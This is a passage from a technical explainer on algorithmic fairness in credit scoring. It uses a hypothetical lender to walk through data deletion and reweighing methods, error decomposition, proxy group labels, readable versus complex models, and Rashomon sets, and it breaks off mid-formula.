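Suppose the lender's losses are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives weights of about 0.4 and 0.6. A record with an effect of +0.02 on A and −0.03 on B scores −0.01, so the lender deletes it. If the effect on A were +0.05, the score would be slightly positive and the lender would keep the record, even though it harms B just as much.

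Jain and colleagues deleted about 10,000 of 50,000 records from a set of face photographs labelled "young" or "old", which raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. Balancing the dataset would have required deleting 30,000. Many of the records that looked most harmful had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey.

They also tried a rule that a person could describe in words, deleting five whole categories, including "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. This reached 68.4%. An auditor can read and challenge such a rule much more easily than a list of 10,000 deletions, but worst-group accuracy was about 7 points lower.

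### Newer methods

For a lender, the most relevant successor is the method Yang and colleagues proposed in late 2025, because they tested it on tables of personal data. They estimate each record's effect on both groups, then reduce the weight of records that favour the advantaged group. On the German credit data, this cut the gap in selection rates from 13.5 to 4.0 points, and accuracy rose from 76% to 79%. On the much larger census dataset, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 points.

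*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies a weakness in methods that add up the effects of single records, as D3M does. If a file contains two nearly identical records that both harm group B, deleting one changes little because the other remains. A method that scores each record separately can therefore underestimate the harm they do together. The paper's method accounts for such interactions and estimates the effect of a set of records substantially better than earlier methods.

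If the lender already forces its model to keep a gap small during training, deleting a record also changes how that constraint operates. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) accounts for this change. On a dataset of 108,501 faces, its method found more harmful records than TRAK did, but the test measured the improvement on only one misclassified photograph.

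Other methods don't need group labels. Fazla and Hashemi first train a model to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, which in Waterbirds is the background. The photographs that are hardest for this model mostly show birds in unusual places, so they keep those first. They then train a second model to learn what the first one missed, and use it to choose the rest of the photographs to keep. With 10% of the data, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for standard training on all of it, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives more weight to suspected minority records and reports an increase from 57.3% to 80.8% on the same dataset in a single run, although the method flagged about twice as many records as there were in the minority.

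The gains are hard to compare because the starting points, 57.3% and 81.2%, depend so much on how researchers set up ordinary training. The bigger difficulty for a lender is that most of this evidence comes from images. The background of a photograph clearly doesn't determine what kind of bird is in it, but it is much less clear whether irregular income is a misleading pattern or a real risk, and the methods use the recorded labels to distinguish the two. If branches marked loans to group B as bad too readily, a method could delete the correct records and keep the unfair ones.

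### What new data would fix

Selecting from existing records cannot supply information that the lender never collected. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts to work out what is missing. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule for the available features. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the extra error that arises because the chosen type of model is too simple or otherwise unsuitable. Variance is the error that comes from having trained on one particular sample of records. The gap between two groups is the sum of the three differences:

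$$\text{gap} = \left|(N_A - N_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B)\right|$$

The remedy for a difference in bias between groups is a better model. For a difference in variance it is more records, and for a difference in noise it is better features. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, then without new information a model can close the gap only by predicting worse than it could for at least one group, as the lottery described earlier does.

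The lender can estimate how much additional records would help by training models on samples of different sizes and testing them on borrowers left out of the training data. The error usually follows a curve of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, where $n$ is the number of training records from the group and $\delta$ is the error that remains however many records the lender collects. The lender currently refuses 30% of good borrowers in A and 40% in B. Suppose its fitted curves, in percentages, are $28 + 49/\sqrt{n}$ for A and $32 + 160/\sqrt{n}$ for B.

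| Training records | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from each group | 32.9% | 48.0% | 15.1 points |
| 600 from A, 400 from B (today) | 30.0% | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1,600 from each group | 29.2% | 36.0% | 6.8 points |
| 6,400 from each group | 28.6% | 34.0% | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 28.0% | 32.0% | 4.0 points |

On these curves, variance accounts for 6 of today's 10 points, and more records would eventually remove them. The other 4 come from bias or noise. To reach its published target of 5 points by adding only borrowers from B, the lender would need about 2,850 of them, seven times as many as it has. These projections are rough because the lender has only 120 good borrowers in B, and Chen and colleagues warn that $\delta$ is often hard to estimate from a limited sample.

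They found a similar pattern in the census data. The share of high earners whom their model missed differed between men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

Separating noise from bias is harder. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often can't estimate either directly, because nobody knows the best possible rule. The lender can still compare two models that use the same features, since the noise is the same for both. If a much more flexible model leaves the 4 points unchanged, missing features become the more likely explanation.

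To find out which features were missing, Chen and colleagues looked for types of people with unusually large gaps. Among managers and executives, their model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that more detailed job categories for managers could help. At the lender, the same search might find a large gap among seasonal workers, and a record of income over a full year might show which of them can afford a loan.

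A feature like that also improves the explanation. The lender could tell a refused applicant that her income over the past year was too low for the repayments, instead of pointing to gaps in her employment. More records of the same kind would not add new reasons, but they would make the existing ones depend less on which borrowers happened to be in the file.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

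Most of these tests require data on who belongs to which group, which lenders often lack, partly because of the legal limits described earlier. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes two substitutes. One is to predict each person's group, as many American lenders do from surnames and addresses. The other is to use groups that software finds automatically.

Wrong guesses about group membership can hide part of a gap, as in the lender's file earlier, but they can also exaggerate it. Suppose the lender's guesses place 60 members of A in group B and 80 members of B in group A. The measured gap shrinks if these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. But address may affect both the guess and the score. Members of B who live in mostly-A postcodes are then more likely both to be counted as A and to get a loan, which can widen the measured gap. In the last row of the table,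 the lender approved 60 of the 80 misplaced members of B and 10 of the 60 misplaced members of A.

| | Approved in "A" | Approved in "B" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Guessed groups, errors unrelated to approval | 47% | 29% | 18 points |
| Guessed groups, errors related to approval | 56% | 13% | 43 points |

Correcting the model with guessed groups can also fail. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can treat the guessed groups equally but the true groups differently, even when each guess is the most likely one given the features. If the same people are misplaced, the lender could approve 40% of each guessed group but 48% of true group A and 28% of true group B.

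If software finds the groups itself, nobody has to guess anyone's ethnic origin. Jain and colleagues built a version of D3M that looks for validation records whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training records. On the photographs of faces, it did as well as the version with group labels. But they acknowledge that no such method can always work, because any imperfect model is wrong about everyone in some set of people. The software might also pick out a group such as seasonal workers when the law is about ethnic origin.

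The lender can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking a sample of borrowers to state their group voluntarily. A sample is enough because D3M needs group labels only for its validation set. The same sample would show how often guesses from surnames and addresses are wrong, and whether the errors are related to approval. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the lender should compare the repayment rates of the two before relying on the sample.

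## Correcting the data before training

The lender can also alter its training data so that group membership and repayment are no longer correlated, then train an ordinary model on the result. This is called preprocessing. The lender could give some records more weight than others, change some labels, shift the features until the two groups look alike, or replace the features with new ones that hide group membership. For all four methods, the lender must know who belongs to which group, at least during training. The methods differ greatly in how well an applicant can still understand the decision.

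### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each record a weight that depends only on its group and its label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, define the weight of a record with group $g$ and label $y$ as

$$W(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In the lender's file, 60% of borrowers belong to group A and 48% of all loans are good, so 28.8% of records would be good loans to A if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 36%, so the weight is 28.8/36 = 0.8.

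| Records | Number | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans, A | 360 | 28.8% | 36% | 0.8 | 288 |
| Bad loans, A | 240 | 31.2% | 24% | 1.3 | 312 |
| Good loans, B | 120 | 19.2% | 12% | 1.6 | 192 |
| Bad loans, B | 280 | 20.8% | 28% | 0.743 | 208 |

After weighting, good loans make up 48% of each group (288 of 600 in A and 192 of 400 in B). No label or feature has changed. During training, a mistake about a good borrower in B counts twice as much as one about a good borrower in A.

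*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that this helps only if the learning algorithm can use weights. For algorithms that can't, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample with the same proportions, so the lender would draw 288 good loans to A, 312 bad ones, and so on. In a variant called preferential sampling, they duplicate or drop the borderline records first.

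The guarantee covers the weighted file but not the decisions of a model trained on it. If people in B have lower incomes and income predicts repayment, the model will still tend to approve fewer of them.

Logistic regression is a standard model that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if group membership is one of the features in such a model, reweighing multiplies everyone's odds by a fixed factor for their group. At the lender, it multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.62 in A and by 2.15 in B. An applicant from A who scored 55 drops to 43, and one from B who scored 45 rises to 64. This has the same effect as keeping the old scores and changing the threshold from 50 to 62 for A and 32 for B.

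A European lender that openly used group membership to shift its decisions would risk direct discrimination. Kamiran and Calders therefore prefer models that use group membership only in training. Such a model can shift decisions only through proxies such as postcode, so its effect on each group is harder to predict.

### When the groups really differ

The weights may make the model more accurate if unfair record-keeping produced B's 30%, but if the 30% is accurate, they teach the model the wrong base rate. The case worker then sees a score of 64 for the applicant from B and approves the loan, even though only 45 of every 100 similar applicants would repay.

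Ionescu and colleagues simulated this situation in 3,000 repetitions with 10,000 people each, using labels that were correct by construction. In one set-up, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and an illness affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Ordinary logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases. Reweighing raised this to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority.

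After reweighing, the gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from a rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that reweighing had worked.

Reweighing harms small groups more because the weights pull both groups towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger group's. When the group with more illness was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points. The effect had the same direction in all six types of model tested, but with a decision tree the two groups had almost equal miss rates to begin with, and reweighing opened a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. A lender that wants a readable tree should check for such a gap before using the weights.

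Ionescu and colleagues consider reweighing suitable where selection rates ought to be equal and there is evidence that past practice favoured one group and held back the other. Even then, it can overshoot. The auditor's check of late payments earlier suggested that B's true share of good loans might be 40%. Reweighing would raise it to 48% and also lower A's from 60% to 48%, although nobody had found anything wrong with A's records. Correcting the 40 wrong labels would be better. If the lender knew the true rate but not which labels were wrong, it could leave A alone and use milder weights in B, 1.33 for good loans and 0.86 for bad ones, which gives 160 good loans in 400. (The section on monitoring describes what happened when Amsterdam reweighed the data for a welfare model.)

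### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, which they call massaging.

1. Train a model on the file and score every borrower.
2. List B's bad loans from the highest score down, and A's good loans from the lowest score up.
3. Calculate how many labels to change in each list. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ borrowers in the groups and $n$ in total, the number is

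$$M = \text{gap in base rates} \times \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n}.$$

4. Change the labels of the first $M$ loans in each list, then train the final model on the altered file.

For the lender, $M$ is 0.30 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 72. Relabelling 72 loans in each group leaves 288 good loans in A and 192 in B. That is 48% of each group, the same as the overall rate before relabelling. Kamiran and Calders show that closing the gap without changing the total number of good loans requires at least this many changes.

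If the original labels were right, all 144 new ones are wrong. A model that matched the relabeled data perfectly would then be 14.4 percentage points less accurate than one that predicted every repayment correctly. It would make the mistakes described earlier under demographic parity.

*Pre-processing Algorithms*, a teaching text, describes relabelling as an attempt to reduce historical bias. Relabelling makes most sense when the labels are opinions. In Kamiran and Calders's example of ten job applicants, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women. Relabelling the highest-scoring rejected woman (40%) as accepted and the lowest-scoring accepted man (69%) as rejected closes the gap. Somebody could reasonably argue that the employer should have decided that way, but it is much harder to defend labelling as defaulters 72 people who repaid their loans.

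The choice of whom to relabel is also questionable, because the scores come from a model trained on the suspect records. The people past decisions hurt most may score too low to be chosen.

### Shifting the features

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* proposed an early version, which software toolkits call the disparate impact remover. It replaces each person's value with the value that has the same rank in a distribution shared by both groups. One common formula is

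$$\tilde{a} = F^{-1}\bigl(F_g(a)\bigr),$$

where $F_g(a)$ is the share of group $g$ with a value of $a$ or less, and $F^{-1}$ turns that rank into a value for the whole population.

Suppose an income of €36,000 is higher than 70% of incomes in group A, €24,000 is higher than 70% of those in group B, and €31,000 is higher than 70% of all incomes. The lender records €31,000 for both an applicant from A who earns €36,000 and an applicant from B who earns €24,000. Applicants keep their order within their group, but the adjusted income contains no information about group membership, so any rule based on it alone will approve the same share of each group.

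The guarantee fails with several features, as Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. Suppose half of each group has a high adjusted income and half has high adjusted debts. In group A, the people with high incomes have low debts, while in group B they have high debts. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but a rule that requires a high income and low debts approves half of group A and nobody in group B. Adjusting all the features jointly would solve this, but it requires estimating how every feature depends on the others within each group, which is very hard with limited data.

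The method also treats equal rank as equal merit, but an applicant with €24,000 has less money for repayments than one with €36,000, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Learning a new representation

The most drastic method discards the original features. In a version that Zemel, Wu and colleagues published in 2013, an algorithm invents a small number of typical applicants, called prototypes, and describes each real applicant by how closely she resembles each one. It searches for prototypes that minimise

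$$L = a_z L_z + a_x L_x + a_y L_y.$$

$L_z$ measures how far the groups differ in their average resemblance to each prototype. $L_x$ measures how much information about the original features is lost, and $L_y$ measures errors in predicting the label. The developer chooses the three multipliers $a_z$, $a_x$ and $a_y$.

Suppose two prototypes have scores of 60 and 20. An applicant who is 70% like the first and 30% like the second scores 48. If $L_z$ is zero, both groups have the same average score, but they can still have different selection rates. For example, everyone in A might be an even mix of the two prototypes and score 40, while half of B matches the first prototype completely and the other half matches the second. With a threshold of 50, the lender would approve half of B and nobody in A.

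The method can also erase the distinction that the model is meant to predict. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied it to three standard datasets. In the German credit data, it raised the number of people labelled good credit risks from 700 out of 1,000 to all 1,000. In the COMPAS data, it cut the number of people with a favourable label from 2,795 to 161. Both changes bring the groups closer to equality by giving all or most people the same label, which makes the labels useless for deciding between individuals.

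### What an applicant can still recognise

Reweighing and relabelling leave features such as income unchanged, so the lender can still use any of the explanations described earlier. But they change how much an applicant has to improve. With the group-specific shift above, the applicant from A now needs what used to be a score of 62, so the debt repayment in her counterfactual explanation would be larger than before. The changes a counterfactual recommends depend on the shape of the boundary between approval and refusal, which is why *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines reweighing and two kinds of resampling.

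Relabelling can also make explanations misleading. If the lender tells an applicant that people with debts like hers usually default, some of those defaults may be loans that were repaid and then relabelled.

With shifted features, an applicant who earns €24,000 could receive a letter saying that her adjusted income of €31,000 is below the required €33,000. She has never earned €31,000 and cannot work out how much more she needs to earn. A letter saying that she is 70% like prototype 1 would be even less useful to her.

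The lender could compute SHAP values for the transformation and the model together, so that the values refer to an applicant's real income. However, the formula for shifting features takes each applicant's group as an input at the time of the decision, so a faithful attribution would have to include a value for group membership. Reweighing avoids this if the lender leaves the group column out of the model.

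### Readable rules for Swiss unemployment programmes

Bearth and colleagues tried to shift the features and still produce a rule that people could read. They used records of 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers could send them to vocational, computer or language courses, an employment programme or help with job searching, or assign them no programme. The researchers wanted the rule to maximise the number of months people worked over the following 31 months, while giving men and women, and Swiss and foreign citizens, the same chance of each programme.

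The study first used all the data on file to estimate how many months each person would work under each option. It then built a small decision tree that assigned programmes based on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. To make the tree fairer, it replaced each of these features with the person's rank within their own group: Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men or foreign women. A split in the tree might then be "past earnings above the 40th percentile", which few people could apply to themselves.

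The last step converts each split from a rank back to the value at that rank in each group, so the 40th percentile might become 50,000 francs for Swiss men and 25,000 for foreign women. If nobody in a group has exactly that rank, the method interpolates between the values of the two people closest to it.

Features with many identical values need an extra step. Having a degree, for example, is a yes-or-no feature, so a cutoff in the ranks can fall among the people who have one. The translated tree then splits those people at random, sending, say, 80% one way and 20% the other.

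The table gives results for people whose records the researchers had not used to build the rules. Cramér's V measures how strongly the assigned programme depends on the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Rule | Readable? | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | No | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | No | 18.17 | 0.097 |
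| The same, with estimates adjusted for fairness | No | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Computer course for everyone | Yes | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | Yes | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | Yes | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features | No | 17.88 | 0.089 |
| The same tree, translated back | Yes | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Translated tree, with estimates adjusted too | Yes | 17.88 | 0.077 |

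Deleting sex and nationality reduced the dependence on group from 0.459 to 0.266, and adjusting the features reduced it to 0.089. The translation then restored readability with almost no loss. Bearth and colleagues prefer the last tree in the table, which assigns 81% of people to computer courses and the rest to vocational ones.

The study concludes that fairness worsened outcomes only slightly in this case, but the choice of programme made little difference anyway. Sending everyone to a computer course gives 17.87 months, only about a quarter of a day per person less than the preferred tree. The study therefore can't show how much fairness would worsen outcomes where the choice matters more. The large lead over caseworkers is also misleading, because the caseworkers had limited budgets and left 74.5% of people without a programme, while the simulated rules put everyone on a course. On this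 measure, the caseworkers' decisions also depended slightly less on group than the preferred tree's did.

The averages also hide individual gains and losses. Compared with the tree that only leaves out sex and nationality, the preferred tree made no difference on average for 90% of people. About 5% belonged to clusters that lost one or two months of work on average, and another 5% to clusters that gained about as much. Those affected were older than the rest (about 42 on average, compared with 36) and had earned much less before losing their jobs. The adjustment mostly shifted opportunities among people who were already in a weak position.

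When the researchers counted only work in the final year, the adjusted tree came close to full independence, with a Cramér's V of 0.008. Translating the tree raised this to 0.028, apparently because of the random draws. In that version, leaving out sex and nationality also made the tree less fair than including them did.

The translated tree is readable, but its first splits are on sex and nationality. A lender that copied the method might approve incomes above €30,000 in A and above €20,000 in B. Applicants would find that rule easy to follow, and a refused applicant from A with €25,000 could quote it in a discrimination claim. The unreadable version would treat her the same way, but she couldn't see it. If a random draw decides between two people with the same features, an honest explanation would also have to mention the draw.

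### How much the results vary

Oldfield and colleagues compared reweighing and the disparate impact remover by measuring the gap in the labels of three datasets before training any model. They report that reweighing eliminated the gap in all three and that the remover changed nothing. Reweighing equalises the weighted labels by definition, and the remover never changes labels, so neither result shows how a trained model would behave. When they trained logistic regression on reweighed census data, the gap in selection rates stayed closer to zero across most thresholds, and accuracy remained similar.

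Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested reweighing on trained models, along with seven other methods. They used 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model, each with 20 random train-test splits. Reweighing significantly raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 21 combinations and made no significant difference in the other 11. It lowered the advantaged group's rate in 22. On average, the disadvantaged group's rate rose by 3.6 points and the advantaged group's fell by 4.3, but the largest changes were 14.4 and 17.7 points.

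An attempt to avoid the losses applied the most effective of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged group, which raised the overall selection rate by about one point. This works if the lender can afford the extra loans, but it means using a different procedure depending on the applicant's group.

Other studies disagree about how much reweighing reduces accuracy. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), it made a conventionally trained model less accurate in every scenario and usually improved fairness only modestly. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, used artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. They found reweighing among the three most reliable methods, though it often reduced accuracy measurably. The other two, which adjust a finished model's decisions, offered better trade-offs. Ionescu and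 colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy, but their groups' base rates differed by only about 3 points, so the weights had little to correct. If the original labels are unfair, a successful correction should lower accuracy somewhat.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison. It tested seven methods, including learned representations and the disparate impact remover but not reweighing, on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With five random splits for each combination and an uncorrected model for comparison, the study trained 5,440 models. Many corrections changed the results by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably between datasets. Learned representations often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. For every method, the results depended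 on how well the other features predicted group membership. The lender can measure this in advance with the proxy tests described earlier.

The lender therefore has to test any correction on its own file, and one random split won't be enough. If it sets aside 30% of its records for testing, they will include only about 36 good borrowers from B. The margin of error on the gap in true positive rates would be about 18 points, almost twice the 10-point gap the lender wants to reduce. It should repeat the whole procedure on many splits, as Chen, Li and colleagues did, and report the range of results for each group. Repetition shows how much the results depend on which records are set aside, but every split draws on the same 120 good borrowers from B.

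## Simple models, complex models and the conflict with fairness

After correcting its data, the lender still has to choose between the short points score, which applicants can read, and the 500 decision trees, which they can't read but which might predict repayment better. Researchers disagree about which is fairer. Some argue that high-stakes decisions need readable models, partly because anyone can see their flaws. Others have proved that simple rules discard information in a way that hurts disadvantaged groups.

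### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to read. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as income or past arrests. On such data, which includes loan files, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple methods once the features are well prepared.

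Her main example is COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't test a simple model against machine learning. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did.

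A 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO is a closer comparison for the lender. Entrants had to build a black box, a model that nobody can read, and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted default as well as black boxes on FICO's data. She and her colleagues entered a readable model despite the requirement and won a prize.

Interpreting a model can also make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting its models to find and fix errors in the data. Similarly, a lender that saw its model relying on the branch code might discover that its branches define a bad loan differently.

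Rudin also argues that black boxes cause problems in use. An after-the-fact explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Models that need more data entry are also more exposed to mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. Two identical defendants could get different bail decisions because of a typing error that neither can find. Officials also need to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

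She offers two reasons why organisations still use black boxes. Companies can't easily charge for a three-rule list, and finding the best short model is a hard computing problem. The usual approach is to search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training records } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it prevents at least 10 mistakes in 1,000 records. CORELS solved this kind of problem for the Broward County data in under a minute.

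As with the postcode rule, being readable does not make the three-rule list fair. It explicitly treats young men worse than young women. The penalty on size can also disadvantage a small group. In the earlier example, a question about seasonal work prevented only 10 mistakes but allowed 30 reliable borrowers in group B to get loans. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the search would drop that question.

### The case against simple ones

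In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that such losses are a general problem. In their model, a college, employer or lender ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. Each applicant has features $x$ and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Her true value $f(x)$, such as how well she would do at college, depends only on her features, not on her group.

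Group D's disadvantage is that good features are rarer in it. Let $\mu(x, A)$ be the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features $x$. Whenever $f(x) > f(x')$, the model assumes that

$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

In words, the higher the value, the more applicants from A there are for each one from D.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and lets the others vary, as in "good grades, any essay", and everyone in it gets the cell's average value as a score. Leaving out a feature creates such cells, and so does a decision tree, where each final branch is a cell.

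Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average true value of the people accepted, and its equity, which is the share of them who belong to D. They call one rule strictly better than another if it is at least as good on both counts for every possible number of places, and better on both for some number. Leaving aside exact ties between averages, they prove two theorems:

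1. If a simple rule puts people of different true value in the same cell, some more complex rule is strictly better.
2. If a rule ignores group membership and puts people of different true value in the same cell, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

People often accept a less accurate rule because they expect a simple one to be fairer. According to the first theorem, they could have had a rule that was both more accurate and fairer.

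Take 200 college applicants with good grades, 100 from each group.

| | Strong essay (value 1) | Weak essay (value 0.5) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Group D | 20 | 80 | 0.6 |

If the college doesn't read essays, all 200 applicants fall into one cell and score 0.75. If it then fills 20 places at random, their average value is 0.75 and half go to D. If it reads the essays and admits D's 20 strong writers first, those 20 places have an average value of 1.0 and all go to D. The college can fill any further places at random from the other 180 applicants. With 100 places, the average value is then 0.78 and D gets 56% of the places, both higher than without the essays.

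The general proof uses the same method. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find a cell in which some people from D are better than the average, or some from A are worse, and put a few of them in a separate cell. The hard case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. There, they prove that someone in A must have a higher score than someone in D with identical features, and they correct that difference instead.

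The table also illustrates the second theorem. Without essays, a college that cares only about value has a reason to consider group membership, because applicants from A average 0.9 and those from D 0.6. It would fill all 20 places from A. With essays, it no longer has that reason, because a strong essay is worth the same in either group.

Group membership can even predict an outcome better than a feature that helps determine it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example that also works for loans. Suppose people repay exactly when at least two of three things are true: they have a steady income, low debts and a clean payment record. Each is true of 90% of people in A and 10% of people in D, independently of the others, and the groups are the same size. If a lender can check only one thing about each applicant, 91% of its borrowers repay when it lends to everyone with a steady income, compared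 with 97% when it lends to everyone in A.

Some evidence suggests that employers behave this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After the policies took effect, racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly. Employers who could no longer ask about criminal records may have used race to guess who had one.

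### How far the theorems reach

In the college example, the better rule treats the groups differently. The college accepts a strong writer from D but enters an equally strong writer from A in a lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the groups might be regions or types of school, which colleges are often allowed to consider. A European lender that applied such a rule to groups that differ in ethnic origin would risk direct discrimination.

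No rule that ignores group membership can achieve the same improvement here. If a share $s$ of the accepted applicants wrote strong essays, the average value of everyone accepted is $0.5 + 0.5s$. Under a rule that ignores group, on average 20% of the accepted strong writers and 80% of the accepted weak writers come from D, so D's share of the places is $0.8 - 0.6s$. Any increase in $s$ raises the average value and lowers D's share. Ranking everyone by true value would fill the first 100 places with strong writers, only 20 of them from D, while a random draw would accept about 50 from D. Reading the essays therefore makes the college's choices more accurate but doesn't by itself make them more equitable.

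The definition of equity is also unusual, because it counts every additional person from D as an improvement. If the college gives all 20 places to D, it accepts 20% of D and nobody from A. A random draw accepts 10% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The college could also take ten strong writers from each group, which gives an average value of 1.0 and equal selection rates. That seems better than either extreme, but it also requires the college to use both the essays and group membership.

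The theorems also need D to be consistently worse off. In a counterexample from the same paper, A has a slightly higher average value than D overall (0.182 against 0.174), but D has the higher average both among people who have the most important feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). Adding group membership to a rule based on that feature therefore helps D. A lender would have to check whether D is consistently worse off in its own data.

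The only way to improve some simple rules is to split identical applicants between cells. In practice this means a lottery, which would be hard to justify to the applicants who lose.

The theorems cover rules that put people into cells. These include a short points score that ignores group membership, provided that higher totals go with higher average value, because everyone with the same total forms a cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open what happens with weighted sums that give almost every applicant a different score. A complex model can have the same weakness as a simple one if it lacks relevant information. If the lender never asks about seasonal work, a model with 500 decision trees will still average seasonal workers with people who keep losing jobs.

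Ferry and colleagues describe a later proof that extends the first theorem to yes-or-no classifiers, again by picking out people from chosen groups. The experiments they review have less clear-cut results. In one study, the effect of the number of features on fairness depended on how the protected attribute, the other features and the label were related. In another study, more readable models often performed worse at the same level of fairness, but this varied with the training method.

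### Many models that predict equally well

The first theorem compares a simple rule with the best conceivable complex one, but the lender has to choose among models it can actually train. Researchers call the ones that predict about equally well the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A model belongs to the set if its error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best model. According to Fazelpour, requiring fairness or readability reduces accuracy only when no model in the set is fair or readable enough.

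*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise makes the set of about equally accurate models large, and that a large set of good complex models tends to have simpler models close by. Loan repayment is noisy because, of two people with identical files, one may repay and the other may not. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that noise also makes equally accurate models common in predicting reoffending.

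Equally accurate models can make very different decisions. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined number of mistakes. The lender's current model makes 232 mistakes in 1,000 loans, 156 in A and 76 in B. Another model with 232 mistakes could therefore decide up to 464 of those loans differently.

A much smaller change would close the gap. Suppose another model makes the same decisions in A, but in B it approves 12 more good borrowers and 12 more bad ones. It still makes 76 mistakes in B, and its true positive rate there rises to 70%, the same as in A. Such a model is arithmetically possible, but the lender may not be able to build it with the features it has.

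Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, developed a way to find out. Their method solves

$$\min_h \ \text{gap}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(h) \le \alpha, \quad \text{error}(h) \le \text{error}(h^*) + \epsilon,$$

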